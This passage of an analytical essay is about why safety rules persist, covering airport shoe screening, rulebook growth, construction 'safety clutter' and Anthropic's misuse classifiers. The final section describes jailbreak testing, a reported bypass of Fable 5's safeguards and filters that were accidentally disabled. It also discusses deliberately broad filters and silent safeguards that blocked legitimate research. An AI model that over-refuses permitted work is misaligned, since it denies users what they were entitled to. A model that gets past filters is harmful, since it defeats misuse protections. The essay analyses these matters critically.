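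Two days after that, the agency's head, Kip Hawley, showed reporters X-ray images of a mock-up of Reid's bomb to prove that the checkpoint machines could reveal explosives in shoes. In *Remarks By Assistant Secretary For TSA Kip Hawley On X-ray Shoe Screening*, Hawley (2006) also claimed that each layer of airport security could stop an attack alone and that their combined value was "multiplied". The images were decent evidence that X-raying shoes could work, but not that the layers' value multiplies, which requires them to fail independently.

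### Trying to end it

The TSA soon began looking for a machine that could find explosives in shoes while passengers were wearing them. Orlando's airport installed one in January 2007, and thousands of passengers walked through with their shoes on. The agency switched it off that October because it had failed its latest explosives test, according to AviationPros' *TSA pulls plug on Orlando's ShoeScanner* (2007).

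The TSA later rejected four more shoe scanners because they failed to detect explosives and metal weapons, SecurityInfoWatch reported in *Shoe scanners flunk TSA tests*. By January 2012 it had given up on buying one. A spokeswoman said that no product met its "technical or operational needs", according to Nextgov's *TSA to travelers* (2012).

The TSA narrowed its rule that passengers remove their shoes at checkpoints. Its *Risk Based Security For Passengers 12 and Under* (2011) announced that children could keep their shoes on, so that officers could concentrate on likelier threats. The agency later made a similar exception for passengers aged 75 and over. These passengers could go through the body scanner again if it flagged something, and officers tested more often for traces of explosives. In 2013, the agency also let PreCheck members keep their shoes on.

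This record partly explains why the rule lasted so long. Evidence from the time shows that officials considered removing it, tested what would have made removal possible, and decided against it when the tests failed. Until at least 2012, they seem to have kept the rule for good reason. The following 13 years are harder to judge because there is much less public evidence.

### What happened after the rule ended

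The shoes-off rule ended on 8 July 2025. TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025) promised shorter waits and more "hospitality". It gave the same security reasons as Noem, but did not name a scanner or include test results.

Undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general then tried to get forbidden items through checkpoints. On 26 August, seven weeks after the change, the inspector general sent Secretary Noem an urgent warning. The finding is classified, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that certain full-body scanners "can't scan shoes" and that the new policy had accidentally created a vulnerability. The Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth quotes that report in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy* (2026).

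The department's response was worse than the original mistake, if it was one. It restricted the key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026). Noem told lawmakers that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of that. The department disputes the watchdog's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Duckworth demanded the shoes-off rule's return in April, but in August *Airport Alert* (2026), a bulletin from the airport executives' association AAAE, still listed ending the rule among a departing TSA official's achievements.

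The public can't tell how many airports have the weak scanners, or how often another layer would catch a bomb they miss. But the agency kept the rule in 2007 and 2012 because the machines weren't good enough, and if the leaked finding is right, some still weren't in 2025. The inspector general's testers could have tried the same scanners before the announcement.

The episode also suggests that fear of blame doesn't always protect a safeguard. Ending the shoe rule was popular, and Duckworth accused Noem of doing it for that reason. A politician can get credit for a removal immediately, while an attack that would discredit it may never come, though Noem was blamed even without an attack.

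### Should a rule outlive its incident?

People who defend rules written after incidents say the rules preserve lessons learned from fatal accidents. Someone who joins an organisation 20 years later has never met the victims and sees only the inconvenience.

The history of air security supports this argument, because officials were bad at predicting attacks. Before September 2001, they assumed that hijackers would want to negotiate. A former head of the Federal Aviation Administration later testified that, on the day before the attacks, the agency considered explosives the most dangerous threat to an airliner. An incident does great harm, but it also proves that a threat is real. Yamat describes the changes that followed the attacks, including reinforced cockpit doors and a ban on the small knives the hijackers had used.

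A rule can also prevent attacks without catching anyone. In 1988 a bomb in an unaccompanied suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. US airlines in Europe and the Middle East then had to match every checked bag to a passenger on board. If that check deters bombers from using suitcases, it will find no bombs, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that it is useless.

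Attackers can get around a rule by switching to something it doesn't cover. The plotters of 2006 chose to hide explosives in drinks bottles, and in 2009 a man tried to bring down a plane over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. No shoe rule could have stopped him, and the metal detectors then in use couldn't detect plastic explosives under clothing. It is hard to say whether shoe bombs stopped because of the shoe rule or because terrorists preferred other methods.

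Writing down a lesson doesn't guarantee that anyone learns it, either. At the New York hospital, 25 of the 302 reviews concerned objects left inside patients, and such accidents kept happening after each review. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the remedies, which is plausible. But the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases in eight years is roughly one in 11,000 operations, and there might have been more without the reviews.

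The defence is a better reason to keep the lesson than to keep any particular rule. Reid's attempt showed that a bomb can fit in a shoe, and that will always be true. Making everybody take off their shoes at checkpoints was one way to act on that lesson, and a scanner that worked would be a better one. Removing the rule before the scanner works would mean ignoring the lesson too.

Officials can change such rules quickly when they want to. Three days after banning liquids in 2006, the TSA allowed small amounts of liquid medicine. On 25 September, 46 days after the ban began, it announced that passengers could bring small toiletries in a clear plastic bag. In 2007, after receiving intelligence that terrorists might use remote controls to set off bombs, it trained officers to inspect the devices more closely instead of banning them. The total ban on liquids took away people's medicine and shampoo,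 so officials had to relax it within weeks. The shoe rule lasted nearly 19 years, perhaps partly because taking off your shoes is only a small nuisance.

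## How rulebooks and safety paperwork grow

The airport shoe rule was hard to remove even though it was a single rule. An organisation with hundreds of rules may also find that they create a need for more. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, was 906 pages when Congress passed it. Officials then added about 10,000 pages of regulations on how to carry it out, according to *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023).

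Researchers use the phrase "rules breed rules" for the idea that existing rules lead to new ones. The sociologist Max Weber expected something like this in the early twentieth century, as van Hal recounts in *Investigating drivers of the EU rule stock*, a thesis on European law. Taken literally, the phrase means a rulebook grows like a debt at compound interest, and anyone who wants to keep it the same size must remove rules faster every year.

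### A century of rules at Stanford

March, Schulz and Zhou (2000), in *The Dynamics of Rules*, used Stanford University's archives to study how a rulebook grows. Their data run from the university's founding in 1891 to 1987. They cover the student honour code, faculty appointments and tenure, accounting, purchasing and other administrative matters, according to a 2003 review also titled *The Dynamics of Rules*.

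Written rules leave dated records, so the researchers could follow each one from when the university first wrote it down, through any revisions, to when the university dropped it. They couldn't trace unwritten rules this way, although those may affect what people do far more, as Vakkuri (2002) points out in *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, a Finnish review of the book.

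Schulz (1998), in *Limits to Bureaucratic Growth*, had already used the university's records to test whether having more rules leads an organization to create new ones faster. He borrowed a method from population ecology, in which biologists study how the number of births depends on the size of the population. He found that the university added new rules less often as its total number of rules grew.

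His explanation is that organisations make rules when they meet situations they haven't dealt with before. Each new rule makes some of those situations routine. A university with a rule about sabbaticals can apply it to the next professor who asks for one, so it has fewer new experiences to learn from and fewer reasons to write another rule.

The length of a rulebook can depend heavily on whether existing rules lead to more new ones or fewer. Suppose two universities start with 100 rules each and add ten, net, in the first year. At the first, existing rules lead to new ones, and the total keeps growing by 10% a year, reaching 673 after 20 years and 4,526 after 40. The second writes 12 rules in the first year and drops two. It keeps dropping two a year, but for every 20 rules it has gained, it writes one fewer a year. It has 228 rules after 20 years and 274 after 40, and the total never passes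 300.

Stanford's rulebook kept growing because the university added more rules than it dropped, but Vakkuri reports that the growth wasn't exponential. It also didn't simply follow enrollment, which rose from about 500 students to more than 12,000. The university tended to add administrative rules when it had a problem to deal with, such as a cut in public funding or new government regulation. Dropping old rules also made room for new ones, so removing a rule didn't necessarily leave the rulebook shorter for long.

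The Stanford evidence therefore counts against the idea that bureaucracy must grow out of control. But it doesn't show that the university was good at removing rules, because growth can slow when people write fewer new rules, even if they rarely review the old ones. We also can't tell from the number of rules that ended whether officials overlooked the surviving rules, were afraid to change or remove them, or thought them worth keeping.

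Schulz's explanation may also apply less well to safety rules. Unlike most people at a university, attackers look for situations that the rules don't cover, as the plotters did when they switched from shoes to drinks bottles. A team that faces attackers may never run out of new situations.

### Do other rulebooks slow down?

Van Witteloostuijn and de Jong applied similar methods to Dutch law on higher education between 1960 and 2004. In *Changing national rules* (2008), they found that rules were revised more often than they were created or repealed. They tested whether revisions depended on the number of existing rules, on the minister's age and time in office, or on features of the cabinet such as turnover. Ecological processes, meaning the effects of existing rules, were the most robust influence.

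*Ecology of national rule birth* (2010) extended the approach to new rules. Both Dutch studies support the general idea that a body of rules affects its own development, but it is less clear whether they support Schulz's slowdown. Van Hal lists them among the many studies that favour "rules breed rules". The same list includes the Stanford book, although Schulz's own test found the opposite.

The phrase has two meanings. It can mean that a larger rulebook produces more new rules each year, which Schulz tested and rejected. It can also mean that a rule often needs other rules to make it work, as the health insurance law did. Schulz's finding and this second meaning can both be right, because a law can need 10,000 pages of regulations while the number of new laws falls.

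Other rulebooks have grown. Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn found in *European and national rules as potential red tape drivers* (2012) that every stock of rules they measured in Dutch competition law grew drastically between 1962 and 2010. In *The Ecology of EU Competition Law* (2012), they found the same for the European Union's competition rules and concluded that outside pressures didn't explain all of the growth.

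How fast a rulebook grows also depends on what one counts. The number of legal acts the EU adopts each year has fallen on average. Van Hal used a count of sentences that impose an obligation, which a computer had identified in 181,815 acts by looking for words such as "shall" and "must". By that measure, the EU has been adopting more obligations each year. In energy and economic policy, the two areas van Hal examined most closely, the total number of obligations in force rose continuously and has risen faster in recent years.

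Counts of new rules, including Schulz's, have a serious limitation because they miss additions to existing rules. If officials add paragraphs to old rules instead of writing new ones, the count falls while the burden rises. Dutch laws are revised often, which suggests that this could easily happen.

Rulebooks can shrink, too. One regional water law became shorter overall over 90 years, as long periods of gradual expansion were each followed by a rapid collapse in length. Most of the expansion came from revising existing sections. But somebody has to cut rules for a rulebook to shrink, and governments seldom do. Hinterleitner and colleagues explain that a policy creates supporters who organise to defend it, which makes it harder for politicians to end as time passes. They also mention the experiments on subtraction neglect as a possible cause, but give far more space to political causes.

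### Safety clutter

The archive studies count rules but don't measure whether they are useful. In 2018, the safety researchers Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker introduced the term *safety clutter* for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer.

Their paper is mainly theoretical. It describes the problem and proposes how it arises, but doesn't measure how much clutter there is. In *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues summarise the three proposed mechanisms as duplication, generalisation and over-specification. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), a study from RMIT University in Melbourne, gives examples of all three from building sites.

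*Duplication* means doing several things that serve the same purpose. One contractor's rules for working at height appeared in so many documents that a single change in the law could require 20 updates. Staff sometimes missed one or two, leaving workers with conflicting instructions. Duplication wastes time, and someone who follows an outdated version could fall.

*Generalisation* means applying a rule where it doesn't belong. In Australia, builders must prepare a "safe work method statement" for high-risk construction work that sets out the dangers and how to control them. A union representative complained that some firms also write them for parking a car and walking to the site gate. Raheemy and colleagues give the example of office staff who have to follow the same protocols as people doing dangerous fieldwork.

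*Over-specification* means describing a simple precaution in so much detail that it becomes a burden. The union representative who complained about the car-parking statements also described 32-page statements, and found it hard to remember more than the first few pages. A consultant said statements get that long because people add something after every accident or near miss, but "nobody ever takes anything out".

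An archive researcher would count a method statement as one new rule followed by many revisions. A building firm could therefore seem to have stopped making rules while its method statements grew from two pages to 50.

Rae and his colleagues say all three mechanisms arise because safety activities are easier to add than to remove. One reason is that removal requires stronger proof. A manager who proposes a new form after an accident needs only a plausible account of how it might help, while one who proposes dropping a form has to show that nobody will ever need it. Accidents, audits and new laws also give people occasions to add something, but few organisations have a regular occasion to ask what they could drop.

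### Who keeps the paperwork

Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Nine came from contractors, three from trade unions, two from clients, two from regulators, one from an employers' association and one from a consultancy. All 18 recognised the problem, but those quoted usually blamed somebody else for it.

Contractors blamed clients and auditors for the paperwork. One contractor had gone through nine audits in 20 days. Another dealt with four or five outside auditors a year, each with different views on what a safety system should contain, and had to keep changing the system to satisfy them. A union representative thought safety departments produced glossy procedures to justify their own existence. The employers' representative blamed the threat of prosecution, saying it makes business owners consult a lawyer before they think about anything else.

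A regulator gave the clearest account of why old documents survive, saying that firms keep them because they fear being held to account if they change something and an accident follows. People in another industry therefore talk openly about the fear of blame described earlier for AI engineers. This is still testimony about other people's motives, since the regulator was describing firms.

The fear may also rest on a mistake about the law. Lingard reports in *What is safety clutter, really?* that participants considered the protection offered by defensive paperwork largely illusory. Extra paperwork can even create a legal risk. One contractor pointed out that if the firm's procedure requires a written record and someone does the check without making one, the firm has broken its own rules. A company lawyer who understood this might be more willing to let the firm remove a form.

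One example from the interviews sounds more like subtraction neglect, as with the Lego roof, than fear. A company installed trackers in its vehicles so that it could see where they were at any moment and stay in contact with the drivers, but it still made people fill in a journey management form. The contractor who described this said nobody had really stopped to think about whether the form added anything.

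At least two of the three explanations seem to apply in the same industry, and perhaps in the same firm. The interviews can't show which is more common. Eighteen people is a small sample, and someone who agrees to talk about safety clutter for an hour probably already believes in it. SHINe, the research network behind the study, is also funded by members including large contractors, who would save money from less paperwork. The agreement of unions and regulators is more persuasive, because they have less to gain from lighter rules.

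### How simplifying can add more

Firms notice when their documents have become useless. The employers' representative told Lim and colleagues that method statements had grown so long that no one on site read them. The industry responded with a short card, often called a "Take 5", on which workers assess the risks just before they start a task. The card was meant to do what the method statements no longer did, but the industry kept the method statements as well.

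A one-page summary simplifies a firm's paperwork only if it replaces the long version. If the firm keeps both, it has an extra page to maintain and has to make sure that the two documents agree. Keeping both is a natural mistake because writing a summary feels like simplifying.

Governments can also make rulebooks grow when they try to simplify regulation. Under *functional regulation*, the government requires companies to run a system that keeps work safe and verifies that they have one, instead of prescribing precautions in detail. Størkersen and colleagues (2020) argued in *How deregulation can become overregulation* that companies may respond by writing more rules of their own.

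Replacing specific safety rules with general duties shortens the statute book but increases the paperwork on site, so workers have no reason to notice the deregulation. If the law requires a ladder to be tied at the top, an inspector can look at the ladder. If the law requires the company to manage the risk of falls, the inspector needs evidence of management, which usually means documents. The company doesn't know how much evidence will be enough, so it writes too much, and consultants, certifiers and clients may each ask for more.

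Raheemy and colleagues describe related criticisms of functional regulation, including that it encourages unvalidated audits and compliance checks. Detailed government rules are not clearly better, because a rule can be wrong for a particular site and the company has no power to fix it. Somebody still has to decide what is enough when responsibility for a rule moves from one organisation to another.

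Lifting a ban can also require more rules than keeping it. Hinterleitner and colleagues note that many countries that decriminalised abortion then wrote detailed conditions for when it was legal. The people who must approve a reform may also add to it. The political scientist Steven Teles compares them to toll collectors, because each can demand an exception or an extra provision in return for approval. A safety team that needs six departments to approve a simpler policy could end up with six exceptions to it.

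Organisations can simplify their rules. Mary Barra became General Motors' head of human resources in 2009 and soon replaced a ten-page dress code with the words "dress appropriately", according to The Conversation's *Too many ‘stupid rules’, too little authority* (2026). The article points out that the short version needs people with the authority to use their judgement, and that some will get it wrong. Mistakes about clothing do little harm, but an organisation simplifying a safety rule has to be more careful about whose judgement replaces the deleted text and what happens when that person makes a mistake.

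### Rules in very safe systems

The safer an activity is, the harder it is to find out which rules keep it safe. René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, discussed this problem in *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001). The paper covers systems such as commercial aviation and railways, where disasters had become as rare as one in ten million events.

Amalberti argued that methods which work well in a dangerous system can stop working in a very safe one. When accidents are common, investigators can find their causes and write rules that reduce them. Once accidents are very rare, another similar rule can hardly improve the record. Managers may also read too much into the few failures that remain and write rules for events that are unlikely to recur in the same way. They find it hard to withdraw old rules because nobody can tell which ones produced the good record,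 so the system becomes rigid and overregulated.

Some arithmetic supports him. A railway that runs a million journeys a year, with one disaster in every ten million journeys, should expect a disaster about once in ten years. If the managers dropped a rule and this doubled the danger, to one disaster in five years, they would still have a 55% chance of seeing no disaster in the first three years. The chance would be 74% if dropping the rule had done no harm. The managers would therefore learn almost nothing about the rule's value from three years without a disaster.

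Managers also couldn't tell from a few years of accident records whether a new rule had halved the danger. They would need other evidence, such as near misses or tests. In principle, this uncertainty should make them as cautious about adding rules as about removing them, but in practice they treat the existing record as a reason to keep every rule. That is defensible up to a point, because a railway with almost no accidents is doing something right, and removing rules to find out which ones matter could endanger passengers.

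But the argument is weaker for a rule added last month, which can't have contributed to a good record over the previous 20 years. It is also weaker for an old rule that gets in the way of others. If drivers skip an important check because they have 40 unimportant ones to do, removing some of the unimportant ones is more cautious than keeping them all.

### Is it really clutter?

The research on clutter relies on people's opinions of their paperwork, which are limited evidence because workers would dislike some useful forms too. The interviews did not measure whether sites with fewer documents had fewer accidents. Lim and colleagues say the consequences of removing supposed clutter are untested and warn that firms could remove something that protects people.

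Workers may be especially bad at judging safeguards they can't see working. Raheemy and colleagues mention a survey in which construction workers gave low importance to safety audits and statistical analysis of accidents. The workers may be right, but a bricklayer wouldn't necessarily know if an audit had led to a safer crane.

Accident statistics don't show whether safety paperwork helps, either. Construction employed 9% of Australia's workers in 2023 but had 23% of its deaths at work. Lim and colleagues suggest that there is a fundamental problem, because such figures have persisted despite so much safety management. But the figures could equally mean that construction is dangerous and would be worse without the paperwork.

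Raheemy and colleagues improved on interviews by watching people work. They held three day-long discussions with a panel of 29 construction safety professionals, and one researcher then spent about 200 hours on 11 American building sites. Workers in a pilot had found it hard to describe clutter in the abstract, so the researcher followed crews through whole shifts and asked about each activity as it happened, including what it was for and how long it took. This method reduces memory errors but doesn't measure safety, and the researchers acknowledge that more evidence is needed before anyone can say that clutter causes serious injuries.

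Their classification makes careless removal less likely because it treats clutter as waste within a safety activity rather than the whole activity. Most of their categories are *conditional* clutter, where a useful activity has become too long, irrelevant to the job or hard to access. The remedy is to shorten it, narrow it or make it easier to use. Only *pure* clutter, which has little value however well people carry it out, is a good candidate for outright removal.

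Some evidence on whether more rules improve results comes from studies that didn't set out to examine clutter. According to Hinterleitner and colleagues' summary, Limberg, Steinebach and colleagues (2020) found that more environmental rules improve the environment only if the agencies that enforce them grow as well. Yet in 21 wealthy countries, the average country's set of environmental policies grew fivefold between 1976 and 2020, while the capacity to implement them stayed about the same. Raheemy and colleagues cite similar research on workplaces, in which stricter safety policy reduced accidents but excessive regulation brought diminishing returns.

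Those findings fit what people on building sites say about being overloaded. One contractor estimated spending 70% of their time on administration in some weeks and only 30% on site. If a supervisor's hours are limited, a form that does nothing makes the site less safe by taking time the supervisor would have used to notice hazards. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

Workers are the best source, and often the only one, on whether anyone reads a form, whether they fill it in before the job or afterwards, and whether they have already given the same information elsewhere. They know much less about whether a precaution prevents an accident that happens once in 30 years. The drivers could confirm that the journey management form duplicates what the tracker reports, but before dropping the form, somebody would still have to check that the tracker works on remote roads with no phone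 signal.

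## Anthropic's filters against misuse, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about its filters against misuse for outsiders to follow the main changes from early 2025 to late 2026.

| Date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | First models released with filters against biological weapons | Addition |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | Filters switched off for contractors by mistake | Accidental removal |
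| January 2026 | Cheaper design published to succeed the original filters | Replacement |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 launched with much broader filters | Addition |
| July 2026 | Stricter cybersecurity filter | Addition |
| August 2026 | Biology filter changed to block far fewer harmless questions | Narrowing |
| November 2026 | General release of new frontier models paused until the filters improve | Addition |

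The only outright removal on the list was an accident.

### The first filters

Anthropic announced its Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. They target *jailbreaks*, prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The company worried most about *universal* jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

As Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, the company first writes a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not discuss. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many sample questions and answers of both kinds, and the company trains the classifiers on them. In the original design, which Anthropic described in a paper also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checks what the user types and another checks the model's answer as it appears.

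Anthropic tested the filters on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. Claude's training alone stopped 14% of them, and adding the filters raised this to more than 95%.

A prototype of the classifiers had withstood 183 people who spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break it, but it refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical. The improved version needed 23.7% more computing power than an unprotected model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations, which could easily be chance. In a public challenge that month, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic recommended using other safeguards alongside the classifiers.

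So Anthropic had decent evidence for adding these filters and had measured their drawbacks. Few of the hospital policies or building-site forms came with figures for either.

### Why a written commitment makes a filter hard to drop

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its transparency page. Under the policy, if a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the company may release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In February 2025, Anthropic hoped the classifiers would let it meet that condition.

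The first models with these filters came out in May 2025. Anthropic's safeguards plan, described in its report on meeting the policy's standard for releasing such models, includes real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, and access controls.

Once a company has used a filter to show that it is keeping a promise, removing the filter takes more work than leaving it on. An engineer can't justify removing it just by showing that it rarely stops anything. The company would have to show that the remaining safeguards still meet the standard, or that the model is less dangerous than it had thought. Otherwise it would have to change the policy, and outsiders would notice.

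A commitment is partly meant to make it hard for a company to drop a protection because a competitor has just released something. But it also makes a useless filter hard to remove. Replacing a filter is easier, because the policy requires a level of protection, which a new filter can provide as well as the old one did.

### The redesign of January 2026

Eight months after that first release, Anthropic published a replacement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team developed it in three stages, testing each design.

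Anthropic's researchers began by replacing the separate input and output classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer in light of the question. It was harder to get past but used 50% more computing power than the pair. The researchers note that they could have kept the old output classifier as well, for defence in depth, but they chose the simpler design. This was the closest Anthropic came to deliberately removing a layer.

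Anthropic next split the screening between two classifiers. The first checked every exchange and sent about 10% of them to the second, which was more accurate but used more compute per exchange. The first could be oversensitive because an exchange it flagged only got a second check. Even so, it accounted for about 77% of the system's compute, since it had to process all the traffic.

The final design therefore uses a first screen that needs much less computation, called a *linear probe*. This is a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The researchers estimated that, for one openly available model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate model would need about 8 billion. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. For those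 exchanges, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score slightly more weight.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
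| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is the clearest result. The evidence on security is weaker, despite the decimal places, because the last three rows are based on only two, five and one vulnerabilities respectively. If the final system had been no better than the two-stage one, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability. If it had been as weak as the original, the chance would have been about 12%. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and bounties between rounds.

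The final system refuses more queries than either of the two earlier designs, about 14 more per 100,000 than the two-stage version. Anthropic accepted that small increase because the final system costs about one-eighth as much to run.

In a post about the redesign, Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but this compares two different measures. The older figure, 0.38, is how many percentage points the classifiers added to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The newer figure, 0.05%, is the share of queries the final system flagged during a month-long *shadow deployment*, in which a filter classifies real traffic without blocking anything. The table's last column shows a fairer comparison, a drop from 0.073% to 0.050%, or just under a third.

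It is still an improvement, and it shows that a safety team can simplify part of its stack. The researchers measured the cost and refusal rate of each design, so they could easily spot a wasteful component. They also never had to argue for less safety, since each new design did at least as well in testing as the one before. The probe saves money and also makes a common-cause failure less likely, because its errors overlapped less with the second classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other.

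### Fable 5 and its false blocks

In June 2026 Anthropic released a more capable model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with many more safeguards, went to the public. When one of Fable 5's filters is triggered, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

Many of the false blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to a later Anthropic post, the filters should always block requests for ransomware and should allow debugging and installing patches. The filters also deliberately block a large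 fraction of the tasks in between, which are more useful to defenders than to attackers, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.

Anthropic went further in biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It defended this by saying that it would otherwise have had to delay the release for weeks or months while it improved the filters. That argument is reasonable for people who wanted help with other subjects, such as accounting, but weaker for biologists.

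The filters also made the model difficult for outsiders to measure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards sent to it. The overall score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

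The sharpest complaints concerned a third set of safeguards, which, without notifying users, made Fable 5 less helpful to people building frontier language models. The day after the launch, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) objected that nobody could draw a clear line between that work and other AI research, including safety research. It added that Anthropic's refusals and classifiers had a history of firing too often. On the same page, a user who had been using Fable 5 to find bugs in a 200,000-line project described having a question rejected as "very jarring".

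Anthropic made these safeguards visible within two days and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement to developers, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that visible safeguards are easier to get round, so there would be more false blocks while it improved the classifiers. Anthropic thus made up for the lost secrecy by blocking more. It also promised in the statement that the biology and cybersecurity filters would trigger less often on harmless requests.

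### One stricter filter and one narrower one

On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the bypass did little to help an attacker, because many weaker models could find the same software flaws and every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests in ordinary coding. Anthropic calls the classifier both "new" and "improved", so it may have replaced an older one, but the filters as a whole blocked more afterwards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

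If Anthropic was right about the bypass, this change is hard to justify by the harm it prevented. The company had an interest in playing down the bypass. But its best public model was offline, so it had an obvious reason to tighten the filter however serious the bypass was, and a proposal to leave the filter alone would have had little chance of being accepted.

Five weeks later, Anthropic loosened its biology filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In testing, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or understand their symptoms, but it could not help with virology, toxicology or designing molecules.

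Anthropic reports how much the new classifier reduced blocks, but not how often it misses content it should catch. It says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content and professional research, which could mean 99% of the time or 90%. Without the miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better filter and how much from a more permissive one.

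Anthropic has also started a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards on several Claude models. The program narrows the safeguards, much as PreCheck narrows security screening at American airports.

The broad biology filter may have been easier to narrow because Anthropic had always described it as temporary and users complained about it constantly. The larger cybersecurity margin had the same drawbacks, but a recent bypass and a government order gave Anthropic reasons to keep it.

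### The filters that were off for eleven months

On 14 August Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

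The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It exempted traffic from blocking and also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the dashboards showed no sign of a problem. The exemption had spread to tens of thousands of people whom outside firms, not Anthropic, had vetted. The company concedes that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of those firms, for instance as a red-teamer.

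Once it found the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors and its own staff had sent through the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises, in which people ask dangerous questions as part of their job. Staff read those 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clear misuse, though a handful could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

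Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Most of the conversations were short, and, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company reasoned that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks.

The review is reassuring about the 62 conversations but less so about the red-teaming, which Anthropic thought an attacker could have used as cover. Judging from the figures, about 378 flagged conversations involved red-teaming, and staff read roughly 8% of them. If ten had been real attempts by people posing as testers, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. The review also relied on another Claude model to find suspicious messages, and that model may miss some of the same things as the filters.

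### Were the filters worth having?

The gap resembles an experiment, in that Anthropic switched off a safeguard for 133 million exchanges and, as far as anyone knows, nothing terrible happened. If the filters had refused contractors' requests at the 0.05% rate from the January paper, they would have blocked about 66,500 exchanges, most of them presumably harmless.

Finding no attackers among Anthropic's contractors is very weak evidence that the filters are useless, because hardly anybody wants to build a biological weapon. If one person in a million would try it with an AI model's help, a group of 50,000 people would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one. Anthropic should therefore have expected to find none, whether or not the filters work.

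Contractors also differ from the public. They had given their names to an employer, and most presumably didn't know the filters were off. A known gap in a public product would attract the people the filters are meant to stop. And the models still had their safety training, so we can't infer from the gap what would happen without any protection.

If the classifiers had kept recording without blocking, Anthropic would at least know how many of the 133 million exchanges they would have stopped, and staff could have read a sample of those to estimate how many should have been stopped. The company knew how to do this, since it ran the new filter in shadow deployment in December 2025, while the contractors' filters were off.

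### Safeguards that only seem to be there

Anthropic concluded from the gap that other, similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. In its first Risk Report, in February, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now rates that risk as low.

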